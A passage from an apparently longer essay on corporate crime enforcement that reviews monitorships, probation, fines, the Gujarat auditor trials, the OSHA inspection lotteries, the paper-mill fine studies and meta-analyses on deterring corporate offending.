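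After an explosion at one of Massey Energy's coal mines, the company's chief executive left and Alpha Natural Resources bought it. Prosecutors then imposed reforms on Alpha, though they probably knew little about its managers. Arlen and Kahan add that a large fine would have been better. If Alpha had expected one, it would have paid less for Massey, and the cost would have fallen on the shareholders who owned Massey at the time of the explosion.

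A firm too poor to pay an adequate fine does not meet the condition either. Arlen and Kahan's answer to the deterrence trap is regulation, which can work with smaller fines because inspectors need not wait for a crime. Suppose policing costs a firm $10 million. If the state can punish the firm for not policing only after detecting a crime, and does so one time in 20, the fine must be $200 million. If inspectors can punish the firm whenever they find it isn't policing, and they find this half the time, a $20 million fine is enough. Arlen and Kahan would apply such rules in advance to whole classes of firms, including those whose operations carry a small chance of very costly harm. But the lower fine works only if inspectors can tell real policing from cosmetic compliance, which Arlen and Kahan say is hard before an offence has tested the programme.

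Arlen and Kahan's test gives no reason to order reform at the pump maker. The launch manager gained from grading the fault "minor", but the executive and the directors, who could have changed the system, gained nothing, so in their view an adequate fine should make the directors fix the problem. Stone would reply that the directors first have to find it. Arlen and Kahan limit their analysis to crimes such as fraud and bribery, in which somebody usually knows he is breaking the law. They set aside cases where responsibility is diffuse, as it is in many safety failures. In those cases, the choice is between having an outsider look for the fault and, as some regulators prefer, making rules that require the firm to find it.

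### How a monitor should change a decision

A monitorship usually lasts 18 to 36 months, according to Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, an earlier and longer study. If everything goes to plan, the monitor's work has six steps:

1. The monitor gets access to documents, meetings and staff at every level. At the pump maker, this would include the fault log, the launch calendar and the terms of the manager's bonus.
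2. The monitor makes a diagnosis, tracing the offence to the routines and pressures that allowed it. Here, that means the launch manager's control of the grading.
3. The monitor recommends changes. Ford and Hess want the company to help design them, because staff are more likely to keep up a reform they regard as their own.
4. The monitor tests the changes, usually in yearly reviews. Reading the new policy is not enough. The monitor would follow a sample of fault reports from the engineers to the release meeting, and ask engineers whether they expect trouble for filing one.
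5. The monitor reports to the company and the authority, so that directors and prosecutors hear about a problem from someone other than the managers responsible.
6. The authority can act on the report. A company that breaches a settlement agreement has already admitted the facts, so Arlen and Kahan consider its conviction nearly guaranteed. In 2008 the Justice Department found that Aibel Group had not met its obligations under an agreement over foreign bribery. The firm pleaded guilty to the original offence, paid a $4.2 million fine and went on probation for two years.

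The report and the threat give managers a reason to cooperate that a fine on the company does not. An executive who would lose little from another fine may still lose his job if the monitor tells the directors that he blocked a reform. A monitor can also help a firm whose managers mean well. One of Ford and Hess's interviewees said that companies lose momentum after a crisis passes, and that an outsider who has a timetable and must report to someone keeps the work going.

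A wrong diagnosis makes the later steps ineffective. A monitor who wrongly decides that the pump maker's engineers need more training will recommend training, find that everyone has attended, and report success even though the original problem remains.

### Why monitorships drift from the design

Ford and Hess interviewed 20 people in the United States and Canada in 2008, including nine who had served as monitors for the Justice Department or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They approached 32 monitors, and none of the companies they contacted replied. They had no data on results, so their study can show where monitoring in practice departs from its design, but not whether monitored firms offended less. The Justice Department has since rewritten its rules on choosing and paying monitors, so parts of the study are dated.

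The drift away from fixing the cause of an offence can start in the settlement, before the monitor arrives. Ford and Hess cite Jayne Barnard, who learned from interviews with SEC staff and defence lawyers that the most junior lawyer on a case often drafted the settlement and routinely included a monitor. The company's lawyers then bargained the terms down. The final terms might reflect the company's bargaining strength more than the cause of the offence.

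Of 40 monitors on a 2008 Justice Department list, Ford and Hess found that 30 had worked for the government, 23 of them as prosecutors. Their interviewees mostly attributed this to credibility, not favouritism, because prosecutors want a monitor they trust and the company wants one prosecutors will believe. Compliance consultants complained that former prosecutors know little about how organisations work and tend to blame offences on ignorance of the rules instead of pressure from above. The consultants compete for the same work, but Ford and Hess took the criticism seriously. It seems even stronger in a case about safety, because tracing a fault through a release process takes technical knowledge that few lawyers have.

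The company pays its monitor, and many monitors earn their living by defending companies. Ford and Hess worry that monitors come to see the firm as a client. The two-year ban on hiring the monitor afterwards partly addresses this, but the company still nominates the candidates. A monitor paid by the company can still act against its management. The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb first hired Frederick Lacey, a former judge, as its own adviser, and he later became its monitor. He then recommended that the company dismiss the chief executive who had hired him.

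Monitors also interpret much the same instructions differently. Some monitors in the study treated the company's culture as central to their task. One ignored it because he believed that nobody could measure it. Yet his agreement used much the same wording as the others, and the government had blamed a corrupt culture for the offence in its press releases.

A few monitors have gone too far. At the University of Medicine and Dentistry of New Jersey, the monitor could require any step he thought necessary. After six months he billed $5.8 million, more than the university had allegedly overcharged Medicaid, the public health insurance programme.

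Ford and Hess consider excessive caution by monitors the greater danger, because it suits everyone involved. The company wants a narrow inquiry, the monitor wants to look reasonable to business people, and the prosecutor wants to close the case. Some monitors received little or no comment on their reports. The work can shrink to checking policies and training even if no one is corrupt.

Once the monitor has left, nobody checks whether the reforms last. "Maybe it turned out okay, maybe it didn't, maybe nobody knows," one interviewee said. Because monitors' reports are seldom public, new monitors cannot learn from earlier ones. Interviewees defended the secrecy, saying that staff speak more freely when their words will stay private.

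The legal scholar Miriam Baer objects to the whole design, arguing that a system that sets prosecutors against defence lawyers cannot produce the open, joint problem-solving that Ford and Hess hope for. One of Ford and Hess's own monitors partly agreed, saying that companies stop talking frankly if what they tell the monitor can lead to new charges. Ford and Hess reply that some monitorships have gone well, at least by the monitors' own accounts, and that a reluctant company will not reform without pressure. The first and last steps of the design do conflict, since a stronger threat makes staff more guarded with the monitor. An authority could reduce this conflict by punishing firms more severely for hiding a fault than for the fault itself.

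### Punishment as repair of the firm's character

Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, would make reform the main purpose of corporate punishment. In *Clockwork Corporations* (2018), he treats a company's character as the policies, procedures and culture that dispose it to behave well or badly. He argues that a crime reveals a defect in that character, and that the court's job is to have it repaired. Forcing a person to change their character would violate their liberty and dignity, but Diamantis thinks a company has no inner life to protect. He also considers repair more practical than heavy fines, which harm bystanders. Under his theory, unlike Arlen and Kahan's, a court could order reform at the pump maker without proof that any senior manager had gained.

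His theory is weakest on general deterrence, because the cost of a repair depends on what is broken, not on what the company gained. The pump maker might earn millions by shipping on time, but having another manager grade faults would cost it very little. A rival that heard about the case would conclude that it could take the same risk, keep the profit and, at worst, be made to improve its procedures. Arlen and Kahan raise the same concern about prosecutors who accept reforms in place of money, because other firms will expect the same deal. A court could also order disgorgement or a fine, but the repair would then supplement the fine rather than replace it.

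To repair a company's character, a court also has to know what good character looks like in a company. Experts on corporate governance disagree even about whether the chief executive should chair the board. A court has a better idea of what to repair when an investigation has traced the offence to a particular routine.

### Credit only for results shown later

A second alternative keeps the fine but changes when a company earns a reduction. Companies now get a lower penalty at settlement if they promise reform or have just begun it. Jennings (2021), in *Follow-up Enforcement*, argues that the public is giving up part of the penalty for reform that the company may never deliver. The discounts also do not seem to depend on how badly the company behaved. Haugh and McCartney, in *DPA Discounts*, analysed more than ten years of foreign-bribery settlements. Most companies received about 25% off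 the bottom of the guideline range, and the culpability score had no statistically significant effect on the penalty.

In theory, prosecutors can withdraw the benefit of a settlement agreement if the company offends again. Jennings explains that they seldom do because they often fail to detect the new offence and would rather work on new cases than old settlements. Most agreements also lack a small penalty for minor breaches. Reviving the prosecution could harm employees and shareholders, so prosecutors reserve it for extreme cases. Jennings cites a Public Citizen count of 38 companies that faced another criminal enforcement action after a settlement agreement. Only seven suffered any consequence for breaching the agreement.

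His alternative has three stages. First, the authority and the company set objectives. Then the company looks for root causes, carries out a plan, develops ways to measure the results and adjusts the plan as it learns. Finally, the reforms are assessed, and the company gets credit only for what it can demonstrate. With a $100 million fine, for example, the company might pay the full amount at the start and recover $25 million two years later if the reforms have worked. Its managers would then have a reason to care about the reforms after news coverage of the settlement had ended.

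The assessment is the weak point, because if the $25 million depends on a fall in recorded violations, the company can earn it by finding fewer of them. This is another form of the problem Arlen described. The assessor would have to use tests whose results the company cannot improve by staying silent. At the pump maker, an outsider could enter realistic fault reports without warning and see how many reached the release meeting. Such tests suit routines that staff repeat often, but they are less useful for predicting rare decisions, such as whether an executive would delay a profitable launch.

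### Conditions for monitors and probation to work

Probation has one advantage over a settlement agreement here, because a judge has milder responses to a breach than resentencing the company. In other respects, the two depend on much the same conditions. Supervision should change decisions when:

- managers gain from weak policing that harms the owners, or the firm is unable to find the fault by itself;
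- the order names the routine to change and the person who must change it, or moves the decision to someone without a conflict of interest;
- the supervisor can see daily work and has the skill to trace a failure to its cause;
- the company does not control the supervisor's appointment, scope or future income;
- the authority reads the reports and can impose penalties small enough that it will actually use them;
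- someone tests real decisions, not just documents, and tests them again after the supervisor has left.

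## Field trials and experiments on penalties, inspections and auditors

Some regulators have randomly chosen which factories get an extra inspection, or an auditor the factory did not choose, though prosecutors would be reluctant to assign corporate monitors this way. Random selection matters because authorities normally pick their targets. If an inspector visits a factory after a bad run of accidents, the next year will probably be better even if the visit achieved nothing, because bad runs tend to end. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that the usual comparisons, which match inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones or adjust for their differences, can be highly inaccurate. With random selection, the two groups should be alike on average in everything except the inspection.

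### A fine for late parents

The best-known experiment on fines is about parents. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent was late. After four weeks of counting late arrivals, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten minutes late or more. They added it to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without explanation. The other four centres never had one. The weekly counts give these averages for each centre:

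| Late arrivals per week | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, fine in force | Weeks 17–20, fine withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

In the first week of the fine, the six centres averaged 6.5 late arrivals, fewer than before. The number then climbed to about 17 over the next three weeks.

A fine this small might well fail to deter lateness. Parents rarely came later than half past four, and a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was close to the going rate for the extra time. But Becker's condition does not explain why lateness doubled. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they could imagine that a parent who was late too often would lose the child's place. The fine suggested that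 the owner would not impose a harsher penalty. Parents tested this over the following weeks, found it was true, and had no reason to become more careful when the fine was removed.

The other explanation is that the fine removed parents' guilt about being late. A teacher who stays late without charge is doing parents a favour, and people try not to abuse favours. Once there is a fine, parents can pay to be late as often as they like without feeling guilty. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe this as crowding out, because the payment displaces the parents' own social reasons for being punctual. This explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended only if people who have come to see something as a commodity go on seeing it that way. The data don't show which of the two explanations is correct.

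The first explanation applies more easily to companies. Suppose the pump maker's directors do not know what the regulator does about late fault reports, and fear a ban on sales. They would learn from a first fine of $5,000 that they had been worrying too much. A regulator that starts with token penalties under a new law risks reassuring companies in this way, whereas under an old law their lawyers already know roughly what to expect. The second explanation depends on a parent who makes the decision, pays the fine and sees the teacher every day. In a company, the person who makes the decision may never hear of the fine. Engineers do feel obligations to patients, and a firm that budgets for penalties might weaken that sense of obligation, but an experiment on parents cannot show whether it does.

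The study also does not show that fines generally backfire. It covers ten centres and a trivial offence that the staff always noticed, and Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat is much more relevant to the problem of monitors. In 1996 the state's High Court, dissatisfied with government inspections, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. By the late 2000s plants, auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, well below the estimated cost of taking the samples and analysing them in a laboratory, so some auditors had probably not taken the samples.

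Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the terms for about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories, chosen at random. The trial ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
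- Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks earned more. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also rechecked some plants under the old system without their auditors expecting it. For particulates from boiler chimneys, these auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, and 73% as in a narrow band just below it. The rechecks found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the rechecked readings were within the limit, and the share that auditors had reported as within it was 29 percentage points higher.

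Under the new terms, that gap shrank by about 80%, to roughly 5 points. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks. Several audit firms worked under both systems simultaneously, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the plant had neither chosen nor paid it. This suggests that the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors, and that replacing a lenient auditor under the old terms would have done little to reduce false reporting.

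The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower in the plants audited under the new terms. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think these plants reacted because the regulator would now learn their true pollution levels and kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The regulator was known to use such penalties, and in the year before the trial it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest reports might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them.

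The trial cannot show which of the four changes produced the results, because every plant in the reformed group received all four. Other evidence from the second year suggests that the bonus for accuracy helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a flat fee without rechecks would still allow bribes, and rechecks achieve little if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win clients. Copying only the cheapest change may therefore not work for corporate monitors or for the outside assessors whom AI developers admit.

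### Why doubling inspections achieved little

In a second experiment at the same time in the same state, the regulator doubled how often it inspected a set of plants, which it had to choose at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, report that compliance rose only slightly.

In an early version of the study, Duflo and colleagues found that plants chosen for extra visits were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit. An agency that judged the programme by the number of visits and citations would have considered it a success.

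The likely explanation is that the regulator already knew roughly which plants polluted most. When it chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. The random visits went mostly to plants that polluted less. Duflo and colleagues estimate that each one cost the plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection, since extreme polluters bear most of the penalties. In their simulations based on the trial, the regulator's targeted inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on their model of how plants and the regulator behave, whereas the small rise in compliance was measured directly in the randomized trial. They also found that the regulator still had poor information about who was polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

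The results of the two Gujarat trials are consistent. The auditor trial gave the regulator better information, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The inspection trial mostly added visits to plants that the regulator had little reason to punish. Because that trial assigned the extra inspections by lottery, the effect it measured may be much smaller than the effect of inspections that a knowledgeable official would choose.

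### Workplace inspections in the United States

California's safety agency chose some workplaces at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages, sales or a firm's chance of survival.

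The same three researchers then studied a much larger lottery run by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The agency identified workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, then drew lots among many of them to decide which to inspect. This design avoids much of the difficulty in Gujarat, because the agency had reason to visit every workplace in the draw. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010, including factories, warehouses and nursing homes.

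Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3%, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three years. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard. Arnold Ventures calls it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence. The estimate probably understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never reached about a fifth of the workplaces it had chosen and later inspected about a quarter of those it had not. Among the workplaces it reached, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. At $3,400 an inspection, that works out to about $4,250 for each serious injury prevented, which seems cheap if the estimate is right.

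The larger study deserves more weight than the Californian one, and it suggests a smaller benefit, 3% rather than 9%. The two studies counted different injuries in different workplaces, so the lower figure is not simply a correction of the higher one. Both relied on administrative records of injuries, so a change in reporting could hide or exaggerate a change in safety. The Gujarat auditor trial is stronger on this point because outsiders measured the pollution themselves.

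Neither American study isolates the effect of a fine. The lottery assigned inspections, which can bring advice, a citation and a penalty together. A manager who repairs a machine guard afterwards may have feared another fine, or may not have known before the inspection that the guard was broken. Inspectors can also spot a broken guard more easily than a bad routine. An inspector touring the pump maker's factory for a day would find out who grades the fault reports only if they knew to ask.

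### What managers say they would do

Field trials reveal little about why managers decide as they do. To study this, Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies*, asked 161 people in business, most of them routinely involved in environmental decisions, to imagine themselves in short stories. In one story a manager ignores an order from the Environmental Protection Agency, and in the other he releases a toxic substance into a waterway at 200% above the permitted level. Respondents rated how likely they would be to do the same, from 0 to 10.

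The researchers varied the details of each story at random. In some, a superior had told the manager to break the law. The company might have a hotline, ethics training, random audits or compulsory reporting to the agency, and it might have dismissed, reprimanded or ignored the last employee it caught. Respondents then estimated how likely and how serious various consequences would be for them personally.

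Respondents saw no chance of acting like the manager in 82% of answers about the toxic release and 58% of answers about the ignored order. A one-unit rise on the study's scale of expected legal consequences, such as arrest or a lawsuit, went with 43% lower odds of being willing to offend. For expected informal consequences, such as losing colleagues' respect or one's job, the odds were 51% lower. Legal penalties on the individual also predicted the answers more strongly and consistently than penalties on the firm, which fits the case for fining managers as well as companies.

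Respondents were more willing to offend when they thought it might help their careers. Among those who saw no career advantage, the predicted chance of being willing to offend fell from 31% to 6% as informal consequences went from low to high. Among those who rated the chance of a career advantage at five out of ten, it fell only from 47% to 30%. The difference between these declines narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If it is real, disapproval will be less effective at restraining a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date than one on a fixed salary.

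The researchers asked participants about their fears of punishment rather than assigning those fears, so the fears may not have caused the differences in behavior. A conscientious person may refuse to poison a river and also expect terrible consequences from doing so, without the expectation causing the refusal. The details that the researchers did assign, including audits, hotlines and dismissals, had no statistically significant effect. The sample was small, however, so this does not prove them useless. The margin of error for dismissal includes both a fall of three-quarters in the odds of offending and a rise of about two-thirds.

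The respondents may also be unusual. The researchers approached 48 manufacturers for the first part of the sample, and only two remained in the study. For the second part, about 12% of the people who received a letter logged in to the survey.

Studies of stated intentions can cover offences that never reach an official record, and they let researchers change one feature of a situation while holding the rest constant. But they cannot show what the same person would do at the end of a bad quarter, with a real bonus at stake and a superior waiting for an answer. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007), an earlier report from the same project, found little evidence in company-level data that either punishment or persuasion deterred violations. Company-level data have their own defects, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a stated fear of prosecution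 as a measure of deterrence.

The stories also make the choice clearer than it often is in practice. Each describes an obvious violation committed by one manager. The pump maker's manager thought he was grading a fault, so if a survey had asked whether he would knowingly ship a dangerous pump, he would probably have answered "no chance" and meant it.

### From auditors and inspections to monitors

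A randomized experiment in Gujarat gives firm evidence that auditors reported more truthfully, and plants polluted less, when the plant did not choose or pay the auditor and someone rechecked the auditor's work. The evidence that an inspection by itself makes a workplace safer is weaker, and the benefit is probably modest. None of the experiments in this section assigned firms a monitor or a term of probation.

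The Gujarat result only partly applies to monitors, because a company still nominates and pays its monitor. Rechecking would also be harder. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit, but there is no such limit for how freely engineers speak or how readily an executive delays a launch. The second team could still review the same sample of fault reports as the monitor and check whether it reaches the same conclusions.

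A trial that assigned monitors to companies at random would include too few companies to detect anything but an enormous effect. Arlen and Kahan's count implies only about 57 agreements with monitors in seven years, while OSHA's lottery, with more than 13,000 workplaces, was barely large enough to detect a 3% improvement. Randomizing within a monitored company is more promising. A monitor responsible for 40 factories could choose at random which 20 to reform first, then have outsiders test all 40 before starting on the rest. This could show whether the monitor's reforms changed decisions, though not whether the company needed a monitor.

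## Statistical studies of fines and compliance

Regulators do not assign fines at random, so researchers have to study the effects of real fines using official records. They typically follow a few hundred factories for several years and check whether violations become less frequent in the months after a fine, adjusting for other influences such as the season, market conditions and the number of inspections.

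Those adjustments matter because regulators choose whom to fine. If a regulator fines the ten worst factories in a state, they may still be worse than the rest a year later, and a simple comparison will make it look as if fines do nothing or even cause violations. A fine after an unusually bad few months, or an inspection after a run of accidents, can seem to work when the factory would have improved anyway. To address these problems, researchers can compare each factory with its own usual record or study how unfined factories react when another factory is fined.

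### Fines on American paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, applied both remedies to the records of 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill's permit limited two water pollutants, suspended solids and organic matter that uses up oxygen as it decays. The records contain 423 violations but only 24 fines, which ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000.

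The mills had to measure their own discharges and report them every month. This makes the data better than most, because a violation could enter the record without an inspector discovering it. A mill could lie, but an employee who falsified a report risked prison, and Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills reported differently when an inspector was present. That check is imperfect, since inspectors had to discuss each visit with management in advance, and a mill could have cut its discharges for the visit.

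For each monthly report, Shimshack and Ward checked whether the regulator had fined any mill in the same state in the previous year, and whether it had fined that mill. They estimate that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from an effect common to every mill in the state, which was 64% on its own. The extra effect on the fined mill was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Since the other mills far outnumber the fined one, most of the improvement was general deterrence. In the second year, the common effect fell to about 27%, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect.

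The two-thirds reduction applies to a small number of violations. About 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a state with ten mills would have two or three violations a year, and one fine would prevent one or two of them.

The same records show how much a regulator's choice of targets can distort a simple analysis. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect in either direction from formal orders without a fine once they allowed for each mill's usual record. Without that adjustment, such orders appear to backfire, because mills that had received one went on to violate significantly more often. The adjustment removed about three-quarters of that association, and the rest could easily be chance.

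The study may instead overstate the effect of fines, which is harder to rule out. Bad spells at a mill faded within about three months, and the average fine arrived more than five months after the violation, so most mills would have returned to normal before the regulator acted. But a state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in ways the records do not capture. Only eight of the 23 authorities in the study imposed any fines, so the estimate is based on few episodes.

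An extra inspection also reduced violations, though by much less than an extra fine. The size of the fine seems to have mattered less than whether there was one. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a 1% larger fine reduced violations by 0.11%, so doubling the fine would reduce them by only about 7%. This fits their explanation that every mill in the state learns from a fine that the regulator is willing to act. In the Haifa day-care centres, parents may have inferred from a small fine that nothing worse would follow. The mills had seen most violations go unpunished, and they seem to have inferred from a fine that worse could follow.

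### Why mills within the limits also reacted

Shimshack and Ward (2008), in *Enforcement and Over-Compliance*, extended the data to 251 mills and to 2004, and measured the amount of pollution instead of the number of violations. On average, the mills discharged less than 40% of the organic matter that their permits allowed, and about 30% of the solids. When the regulator fined another mill in the state, mills that were already well within their limits cut their discharges further and accounted for most of the overall response, although by Becker's condition such mills have no reason to react to a fine.

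The explanation is that a mill does not fully control what it discharges. Treatment depends on microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature and acidity, often in open basins exposed to the weather. In an invented example, a mill's monthly discharges follow a bell curve with an average of 50% of the limit and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The mill will exceed the limit in about one month in 44. If it lowers its average to 40%, that falls to about one month in 120, so cutting pollution by a fifth reduces the chance of a violation by nearly two-thirds. The same treatment often removes both pollutants, so a mill that reduces one to stay under its limit may discharge less of the other as well.

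A count of violations would miss most of this benefit. It would also miss the change if a pump maker that had always released its products lawfully allowed two more weeks for testing after the regulator fined a rival.

### Which violators to punish

Regulators usually punish frequent violators more severely. In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) asked whether this approach prevents the most violations, using data on 1,001 large industrial plants in 29 states from 2000 to 2006. They classed a plant as a frequent violator if it had serious violations in four or more months over about seven years. Frequent violators paid about six times as much per violation as other plants, with unpunished violations counted as zero.

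At those levels, a little extra enforcement prevents ten times as many violations if the regulator aims it at infrequent violators. Each fine takes staff time and negotiation, and exposes the regulator to appeals and political pressure. Threatening a plant that hardly ever violates adds almost none of this burden because the regulator seldom has to carry out the threat, whereas it has to repeatedly fine a plant that violates every few months.

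The calculation depends on two quantities. Let *P* be the expected fine for a violation, and let *e* be the percentage by which violations fall when *P* rises by 1%. If the regulator's costs rise in proportion to the fines it imposes, then the cost of preventing one more violation is proportional to

*P* × (1/*e* − 1)

Shimshack and Ward estimate *e* at 0.08 to 0.10 for frequent violators and 0.15 to 0.20 for infrequent ones. If we use the midpoint of each range and a *P* six times as high for frequent violators, preventing one of their violations costs about 13 times as much as preventing one by an infrequent violator. This rough figure is consistent with the paper's result of more than ten times.

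Frequent violators do respond to fines, and in absolute numbers they cut more violations than the others because they have more to cut. The result does not support waiving their penalties, since it concerns small changes from penalties that were already much heavier for them.

It also treats every serious violation as equally bad. A regulator may reduce harm more by concentrating on the dirtiest plants, as in Gujarat.

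The number of violations can also fall while the most profitable ones continue, such as the large Clean Air Act violations that Atkinson estimates are still profitable after the fine. That estimate is compatible with the results for water pollution. Shimshack and Ward explain that a plant can usually improve its compliance with a water permit quickly by giving more attention to training and maintenance, without buying expensive equipment. A $48,000 fine could well persuade a plant to do that, but it would do little to persuade a company that was saving $50 million by not installing a filter.

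### What publicity adds to a fine

Other companies can learn from a fine only if they hear about it. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, a trade-press article in Safety+Health, reports that the policy applied to fines of at least $40,000 and that OSHA sent the releases to local media and industry publications.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as a substitute for an experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA publicised only the larger fine. If other workplaces improve more after the larger fine, publicity is the likely cause, because the extra $2,000 is trivial. The comparison would mislead if companies near the threshold could bargain their fines down to just below it.

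Johnson found that after OSHA issued a press release about fining a workplace, other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. ProSales' *Study*, a trade-press report, puts the improvement in compliance at 73%. The fall in injuries suggests that employers did more than prepare for inspections. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. At $3,400 each, the cost of an inspection in OSHA's lottery, they would have cost more than $700,000. But OSHA has to inspect and fine a workplace before it can announce the fine, so publicity can add to the effect of enforcement but cannot replace it.

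The evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. If so, the effect depends on workers reading the news and being able to act on it. According to an American Economic Association article, the decline of unions and local newspapers might weaken the effect, though social media could partly take their place.

### What the pooled reviews found

Each of these studies covers one regulator's rules, and two cover a single industry. To get a more general answer, reviewers use meta-analysis, which converts the results of many studies to a common scale and averages them. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) does this for studies of laws, inspections, penalties and other official measures against corporate crime. The table shows its averages for companies from studies that compared firms at one point in time. A positive correlation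 means less offending, and an interval that includes zero means the average could be due to chance.

| What the studies examined | Results pooled | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Regulatory policies, such as inspections | 18 | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several kinds of measure together | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

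Only the combined measures have a statistically significant effect. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar conclusion from 80 effect sizes in 58 studies. Regulatory policy on its own had a significant effect on companies, but not consistently across types of study. Combined measures had a consistent effect on both individuals and companies. The paper concludes that a mixture of interventions will probably do most to reduce corporate crime, and that regular inspections with a cooperative or educational element are also promising.

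The 2014 figures show only a small difference between punishment alone and combined measures. The average correlations are 0.08 and 0.11, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. Six results narrowly reached statistical significance, and ten narrowly missed it. Even a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation in offending. Combined measures may well work better, because an inspection can reveal a fault and a fine then gives someone a reason to repair it, but these averages cannot establish that they do.

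CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's guide to research on crime prevention, rates corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective", citing the average effects of laws, regulatory policies and punitive sanctions in a 2014 review by Simpson and colleagues. The data do not support so firm a rating, because the confidence interval for punitive sanctions includes both zero and an effect twice as large as the average. Simpson and colleagues call their basic findings inconclusive, and their abstract describes the quality of the evidence as low.

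In an evidence map, 3ie, an organisation that promotes the evaluation of public programmes, gives the meta-analysis by Simpson and colleagues a "High" confidence level and the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues a "Low" one. The low rating is a reason for caution about the later review's more favourable result for regulatory policy alone.

Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, found the conclusions of the 2016 review credible within the limits of the data but objected to what it counted. Schell-Busey and colleagues had called for more consistent measures of corporate crime. Braithwaite replied that governments enforce workplace safety laws to reduce deaths and injuries, not for the sake of compliance itself. Studies that link inspections to lower injury rates do not measure crime, so the meta-analysis did not include them, though they bear directly on its question. The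 OSHA inspection lottery is one such study. Measures of crime would also miss the finding that law-abiding mills cut their pollution. Braithwaite added that a result in favour of mixed measures does not show which measures to mix or how.

Newer reviews have not settled the matter. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2021), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Compliance*, finds some support for fines, but only in the short term and only when they are very high. The paper mill results fit the claim about duration, since the effect faded in the second year, but not the claim about size.

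*Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies that followed companies over time. It describes patterns of offending but does not pool effects, because most of the underlying data are unavailable for reanalysis. Many companies offended occasionally, while others offended often or never, so the distinction between frequent and infrequent violators applies well beyond water pollution. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) sets out a plan to update the 2014 meta-analysis, and 3ie's map lists the update as ongoing.

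### Why single studies and reviews disagree

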